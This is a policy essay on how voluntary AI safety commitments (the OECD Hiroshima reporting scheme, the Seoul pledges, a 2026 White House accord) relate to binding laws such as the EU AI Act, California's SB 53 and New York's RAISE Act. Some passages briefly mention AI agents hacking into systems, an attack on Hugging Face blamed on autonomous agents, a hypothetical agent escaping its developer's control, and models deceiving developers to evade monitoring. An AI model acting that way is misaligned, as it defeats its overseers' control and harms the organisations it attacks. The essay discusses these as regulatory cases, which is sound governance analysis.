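The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. For example, developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, but few companies had gone beyond pilots of watermarks and similar tools for tracing AI-made content. Organisations worked with academics and governments more than with civil society. The findings describe what organisations said they did, and none assesses whether a particular organisation had followed the code.

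That judgement would have been difficult to make from the answers. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports and found most of the responses "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results. Most also did not distinguish current practices from planned or experimental ones. Thirteen reports covered company-wide policy, ten combined that with details of specific models, and one focused on the organisation's models, so readers could not easily compare them.

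This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, which a company can answer by saying that it has a policy. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links, including links to pages that companies can later change. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own published documents, even though they had the staff to answer in detail.

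Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that a submitting organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate.

The same rules do provide for a penalty. Organisations that commit to the code and report on it appear, with their names and logos, on a web page under the scheme's brand. The OECD may remove an organisation that hasn't reported for over a year, gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The first ground is easy to apply, and nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 now meet it. The other two depend on somebody discovering the discrepancy, and the OECD has not given anyone that task.

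Like the UN Global Compact, the scheme removes companies that fail to report but doesn't check what they write. Its questionnaire is more detailed than the Compact's and produces answers that critics can quote. The scheme partly meets the test of usable information but barely meets the test of consequences.

Reporting may have a benefit inside companies. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, most of whom had written the answers. Many said that preparing a report had made departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. Others had mainly rearranged public information. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who spent weeks on a report have some reason to think it was worthwhile, and the other eight organisations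 did not give interviews.

### Why doesn't the OECD check the answers?

The organisations that report don't want to be graded. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo that included most of their interviewees, some participants objected strongly. One argument against ranking is that a company that admits a weakness would score below one that hides it, and both would learn to write blander reports. Companies can also stop reporting whenever they like, and those that never started wouldn't be ranked.

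The first part of this argument is right about rankings that rely only on companies' own answers. But that is a reason to check the answers, because a company that hides a weakness can outscore an honest one only if nobody checks. Public comparisons also helped improve the timber labels, but those schemes could lose buyers, while a company that leaves the OECD's list loses very little.

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, described an organisation with a similar difficulty. ICANN, a non-profit body, administers the internet's address directory. Koppell thought that its critics were using one word for five different demands:

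- Transparency: the organisation reveals what it does.
- Liability: it faces consequences for its performance.
- Controllability: it does what those in charge of it want.
- Responsibility: it follows the rules.
- Responsiveness: it meets the needs of the people it serves.

Meeting one of these demands can mean failing another. Koppell argued that conflicting expectations of this kind made ICANN less effective in its first four years, and he called the condition "multiple accountabilities disorder".

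There is little evidence that AI companies suffered from conflicting demands, even though they made promises to many governments. The sponsors of these commitments mostly didn't ask the companies for anything, so there were few demands that could conflict.

Koppell's idea fits the OECD better. Governments want it to monitor companies, while companies want recognition for being open, and the scheme depends on the companies' goodwill. If the OECD checked their answers strictly, it would please governments but might lose the companies. It has leaned towards the companies, and now states in a disclaimer on its list of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what they submit.

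The reports could become more trustworthy without the OECD having to inspect them. Ema and colleagues suggest that quality checks and outside audits might work better through separate mechanisms. Bogen and colleagues want reports to state which parts an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was, when they did it, and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large customers give weight to good reports when buying AI systems. Unless the audits came first, this would reward companies for writing attractive reports rather than for good conduct.

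### One office, or better links between texts?

People who agree that follow-up was weak disagree about how to fix it. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues recommended giving the summits a small permanent core team, to which each host would add its own appointees. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.

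Eighteen months later, after the Paris and New Delhi summits, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) again argued for a more durable arrangement. Participation had grown and hosts were lined up through 2028, but the series still had an "ad hoc" secretariat and let each host set the agenda.

A secretariat is the designated lead in the volunteer's dilemma, and it could have kept the list of missing frameworks on the agenda in New Delhi, but only if governments had told it to. Under the 2025 proposal, hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces, so a host that preferred a new announcement could still ignore the list. The memo also proposes seating leading AI companies alongside governments in discussions of advanced AI, as members or observers. Companies know the most about their models, but a body whose participants include the companies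 it tracks may find it awkward to say which of them have broken their promises.

The other proposal leaves the existing bodies unchanged and connects their texts. The draft report *Decoding AI Governance* sorts instruments into "anchors", which others build on, and "hooks", which attach to them. Brookings brought officials and researchers together in April 2026 to discuss it. Participants liked the idea of maps showing, for instance, that a company following a national framework also follows most of the G7 code. They named the OECD's reporting scheme as an example of an anchor.

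They also warned against "anchor inflation". If too many texts count as foundational, none of them organises the rest, and the original problem returns. This resembles Floridi's complaint about repeated declarations. The need to avoid anchor inflation also limits who can take part, because every sponsor has reason to think its own text deserves to be an anchor, and someone has to turn most of them down.

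Such maps would save effort for companies, which was the participants' main concern, and for watchdogs too. A map that matched the reporting clauses in the Washington and Seoul commitments and the G7 code would have spared Google's critics some of their confusion about which text said what. But a map wouldn't verify what companies report, and it could spread a weakness from one text to the others. If a report to the OECD also counted towards three other pledges, an unverified claim in it would count towards all four.

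The two proposals address different failures and could easily be combined. Links help when people can't tell what a company has committed to, while a secretariat helps when everyone knows but nobody asks the company for it, as with the late frameworks. The second failure was more common after Seoul, so the secretariat seems more useful, provided it has instructions to publish what it finds. The EU did not need to choose between them, because the AI Act gives its AI Office the power to demand documents.

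### Didn't watchdogs do the job anyway?

A defender of the pledges could reply that official monitors matter less than this suggests, because outsiders such as the Midas Project, METR and Wang and colleagues did much of the checking. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, has used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to track how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models.

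Several groups did much the same checking at much the same time, although the volunteer's dilemma predicts that each would leave the work to the others. They probably did so because a researcher who checks gets a publication and a campaign group gets attention and donations, whether or not anyone else has checked. Governments have less incentive, because everyone shares the benefit when a company keeps its word, but a government that challenges the company faces the dispute alone.

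So the main problem was limited access to information, rather than a shortage of people willing to read what companies published. Watchdogs could read that material with few resources, and having several pledges gave them more to compare, but they could not make a company show them anything else. That limit may be getting worse. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately.

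Anthropic's promise to share information about risks with governments was among those that disappeared from its website. The Midas Project could see that the promise was gone, but only Anthropic and the governments could know whether the company was still sharing the information. Outsiders would have needed a government to confirm it.

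## Did the pledges lead to binding rules or stand in for them?

Unlike watchdogs, legislatures can force companies to disclose information and fine them if they refuse. Since 2024, the EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to do things they had only promised to do.

On one account, the pledges serve as drafts of these laws. Companies try out a duty, officials see that it is workable, and legislators adopt it. On another, pledges reduce the pressure to legislate, because officials can say they have acted and companies can argue that a law is unnecessary. Both accounts could be true, since the same pledge might help one legislature write a law and help another avoid writing one.

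A law can resemble a pledge without having come from it. An official document that cites the pledge would be better evidence that it led to the law. Better evidence that pledges stood in for binding rules would be an official who cites one when declining to legislate, or a company that offers one in exchange for lighter rules. Dates also help, because a pledge can't have inspired a bill that already existed or blocked one that had already stalled.

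### From a promise to a legal duty

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest one to trace into law.

| Law | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce severe risks; those that sign the code do so under a written framework, which they give to the AI Office | European Commission, through its AI Office, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
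| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

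Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. The lack of such a requirement was the original pledges' main weakness.

SB 53 also goes further than the Seoul text by making it illegal for a company to ignore its own published framework or make a materially false statement about following it. The company still decides what the framework contains, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

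The EU code changed the promise differently. Signatories must give their full framework to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. A company could therefore satisfy the regulator and still break its Seoul promise to publish its framework.

A provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act until European technical standards are ready, but signing the code does not prove compliance. Unlike following the code, meeting one of those standards will create a legal presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. The Commission must still take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a voluntary promise can affect how much a company pays.

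The most demanding promise, to hold back a model whose risks are too high, fared worse in the United States. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 has no such ban either. Signatories of the EU code agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves, as they do under the Seoul commitments.

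### Did legislators take the idea from the pledges?

The clearest documented link between the pledges and a binding rule is the executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledges at the White House. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government, and the White House said it built on the voluntary commitments of fifteen companies. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

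The pledges' link to California's SB 53 is less direct. In the bill's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The passage names neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Three leading developers had frameworks before Seoul, so the legislature could have observed the practice without any summit. But seven more companies published theirs by the Paris deadline, and without those it would have been harder to call this an industry practice.

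New York is another step removed, because Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law.

The pledges cannot have started the process that led to binding rules in Europe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the White House announcement. The pledges may have influenced the code of practice, which experts drafted after the Seoul summit. The Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it has such codes drawn up, but does not specify which ones.

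Companies have been more explicit about the connection than legislators. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, counts the White House commitments, testing by a federal agency and the EU code among the "building blocks" of a frontier safety framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's approach as "reverse federalism", in which the federal government would codify recent and pending state laws. OpenAI has an interest in this approach, because a law modelled on what a company already does requires it to change little. But the proposal uses voluntary promises as a starting point for legislation, as the first account predicts.

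The pledges probably helped legislators decide what to require, mainly by making safety frameworks more common. None of this evidence shows that the number of pledges mattered. The Biden order followed a single set of commitments, and the California findings refer to company practices that would have looked the same after one pledge.

### Has anyone enforced the new laws?

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as reaching the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Anthropic's deleted commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to prevent a model from acting against its developer's intentions.

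OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. The company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

This resembles OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since in both cases the company interpreted an unclear text in its own favour. Under SB 53, however, the attorney general can investigate and a court can reject the company's reading. But the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework. Violations of a vague framework are harder to prove, so the law gives companies a reason to make their frameworks less precise.

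California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 concerned a different event, the attack on Hugging Face. Private plaintiffs had already sued over that attack, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that their class action relies on the state's computer-fraud law and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use the agents' autonomy as an excuse. If a court accepts this argument, SB 53 will help private plaintiffs even though they have no right to enforce it.

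The European Commission has moved further towards routine supervision. Its AI Office has already sent providers formal requests for information. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risks or take the model off the market. But providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so nobody can judge how well they are enforced.

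### What did companies promise in September 2026?

While states were making voluntary AI commitments legally binding, the federal government obtained more voluntary ones. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", for which the White House later set deadlines. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had signed the earlier White House commitments.

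Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
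3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer mostly repeats earlier promises about testing, though the clause on hacking responds to recent incidents at several of the companies. None of the four layers commits a company to publish an auditor's findings or to hold back a dangerous model. The auditor's reports go to the board, whose members owe their duties to shareholders.

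The accord also lets the company choose its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. The question still matters, because a company that can choose any evaluator can choose a lenient one. The forestry schemes dealt with this by accrediting their auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which took action against Google in 2011 over false privacy claims and could most plausibly treat a broken safety promise as deception.

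The long extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* contain no reference to the 2023 or Seoul commitments, so it is hard to tell whether the accord adds to those promises or replaces them. A signatory that stopped publishing its safety framework, for instance, could say it was following the latest arrangement agreed with its own government.

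### Did the accord take the place of a law?

On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so there was no vote on its merits. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

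The coincidence is weaker evidence for the second account than it seems, because Cruz did not cite the accord among the reasons Roll Call reports. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges", and said federal standards must also address the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The White House also released the accord's text only after Cruz objected.

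Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, provided better evidence that pledges stood in for laws. After meeting the company leaders, he declined to commit to legislation and instead praised their "statement of principles", with its "layers of internal and external review". Trump similarly told reporters that companies could be trusted to regulate themselves because their leaders were "outstanding people".

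Even so, the accord was probably more a result of the lack of legislation than a cause of it, because a president who did not want a law needed something else to announce. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described consensus as elusive and Trump as opposed to regulation. On the same day, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were asking for rules that Washington was in no hurry to write. That fits poorly with the theory that companies sign pledges to prevent legislation.

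The signatories also avoided presenting the accord as enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves open whether the steps will become "laws or regulations" over time. The White House had raised the same possibility in 2023, but three years later Congress had not passed a law based on the 2023 commitments.

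In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom recommending that the state treat developers as meeting its requirements if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The second option would have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty. California did not accept the proposal, and Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

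### Why is there still no British law?

Britain planned to turn voluntary commitments into law. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation in the coming year would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

The government then postponed the bill early in 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration. It delayed the bill again that summer in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright, and had introduced neither by the end of the year.

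Ministers do not seem to have argued that the pledges made a law unnecessary, so the delay in legislating is only weak evidence that pledges relieve pressure to legislate. But the pledges did make it easier to wait. When members of parliament asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the government could point to the companies' agreements, without which it would have had to defend having no rules.

### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

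If Congress overrides (pre-empts) the state laws, the pledges could again become the main rules for American developers. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to meet as many as fifty different sets of requirements for the same model. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws by 99 to 1 in July 2025, but proposals for pre-emption returned within months.

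In December 2025, an executive order citing a patchwork of state laws directed officials to draft recommendations for a federal framework that would pre-empt conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed Congress to act. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, would let states keep enforcing their general laws protecting children, including bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A law such as SB 53, which applies specifically to AI developers, is much more vulnerable to pre-emption.

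Whether pre-emption would weaken accountability depends on what replaces the state laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who drafted a bipartisan AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, wants to require the largest companies to publish safety frameworks, comply with them and undergo outside audits. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reproduces her statement that these companies "should not be operating on the honor system" and that both federal and state regulators should enforce the rules. A federal law on those terms would keep most of what California and New York require and apply it nationwide.

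If a federal law overrode state laws without imposing such duties, developers would still have to comply with the AI Act in Europe, but in the United States they would have only their pledges. That would be the strongest evidence yet for the second account, particularly if Congress cited the September accord as the reason state laws were no longer needed.

The administration has also developed a third approach that is voluntary in name. An executive order in June 2026 had agencies set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026)). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House met the leading developers in August and produced a voluntary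 framework, and that its decision to keep the framework private annoyed smaller labs.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this the functional equivalent of a licensing regime and objects that Congress never authorised it. If that is right, companies do face consequences, because the president can delay a release. But outsiders do not know the standards, so they can't tell whether a company has met them or whether the government has applied them fairly, and would be unable to hold either the company or the president to account.

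### Do the laws pass the three tests?

The new laws settle some arguments the pledges left open. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company can no longer avoid the law's requirements by pointing to a better model. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with its reasoning models would be irrelevant under this definition. The law also requires a report by the day a company deploys a new frontier model, whereas the pledges set no deadline.

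A company could still argue that a release is experimental and so not a deployment under SB 53, which excludes access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would be hard to make for a release open to hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders also usually can't check how much computing a company used. And because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, a fixed computing threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to cover. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027. The EU has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

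Regulators gain more usable information than the public does. SB 53 requires large developers' reports to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, which is close to what Google's critics spent five months asking for. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and must keep the full version for five years. Safety incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year, so the public may learn that an incident happened without learning which company was involved.

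The laws differ most in their penalties. SB 53's duty to follow a framework applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, whereas the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $300 million. A state can fine a company for several violations, and a company found to have broken a safety law could lose customers and investors. But if holding back a model would cost a company a billion dollars in sales, a $1 million fine is not a serious deterrent.

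By these tests, all the laws are better than the pledges, and the AI Act has the strongest penalties. The Illinois law may eventually do best on information, because its auditors won't have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. That depends on how independent the auditors are and how much of what they find becomes public.

### Have the laws reduced the overlap?

The newer accord and laws have mostly added to the earlier pledges. A large American developer that operates in Europe still has its pledges from Washington and Seoul, and now also has the September accord, the AI Act and up to three state laws. The state laws are similar because New York followed California, but they differ in ways that matter in practice.

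Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's servers, without injuring anyone. If the developer has signed the EU code and offers the model in Europe, it has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. California normally allows 15 days, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the developer would have to report this one only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York allows 72 hours for incidents its law covers. A critic who accuses the developer of concealing the attack would again have to work out which text applies.

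Differences between the laws do less damage than differences between the pledges, because each law has its own enforcer. A company that satisfies California's attorney general must still satisfy the European Commission. The extra work falls mainly on compliance staff, who may follow the strictest rule everywhere to save effort. If they do, overlapping laws would raise standards in a way that overlapping pledges did not.

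SB 53 can also reduce duplication without losing enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal requirements then counts as complying with the state's, but it violates California law if it fails to follow them. This provision is much narrower than what OpenAI asked for in its letter, since it covers only incident reports and does not recognise the EU code. It resembles the money-laundering arrangement, in which several bodies relied on one standard.

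None of the pledges had a clause like that, and the new laws don't incorporate or cancel the pledges. For the largest developers this matters less each year, because the laws now cover most of what they promised. But a developer that promised in Seoul to publish a framework falls outside the framework duties in California and New York if its revenue is below $500 million. Unless it offers a sufficiently advanced model in Europe, its framework still depends on that promise, which no government has undertaken to check.
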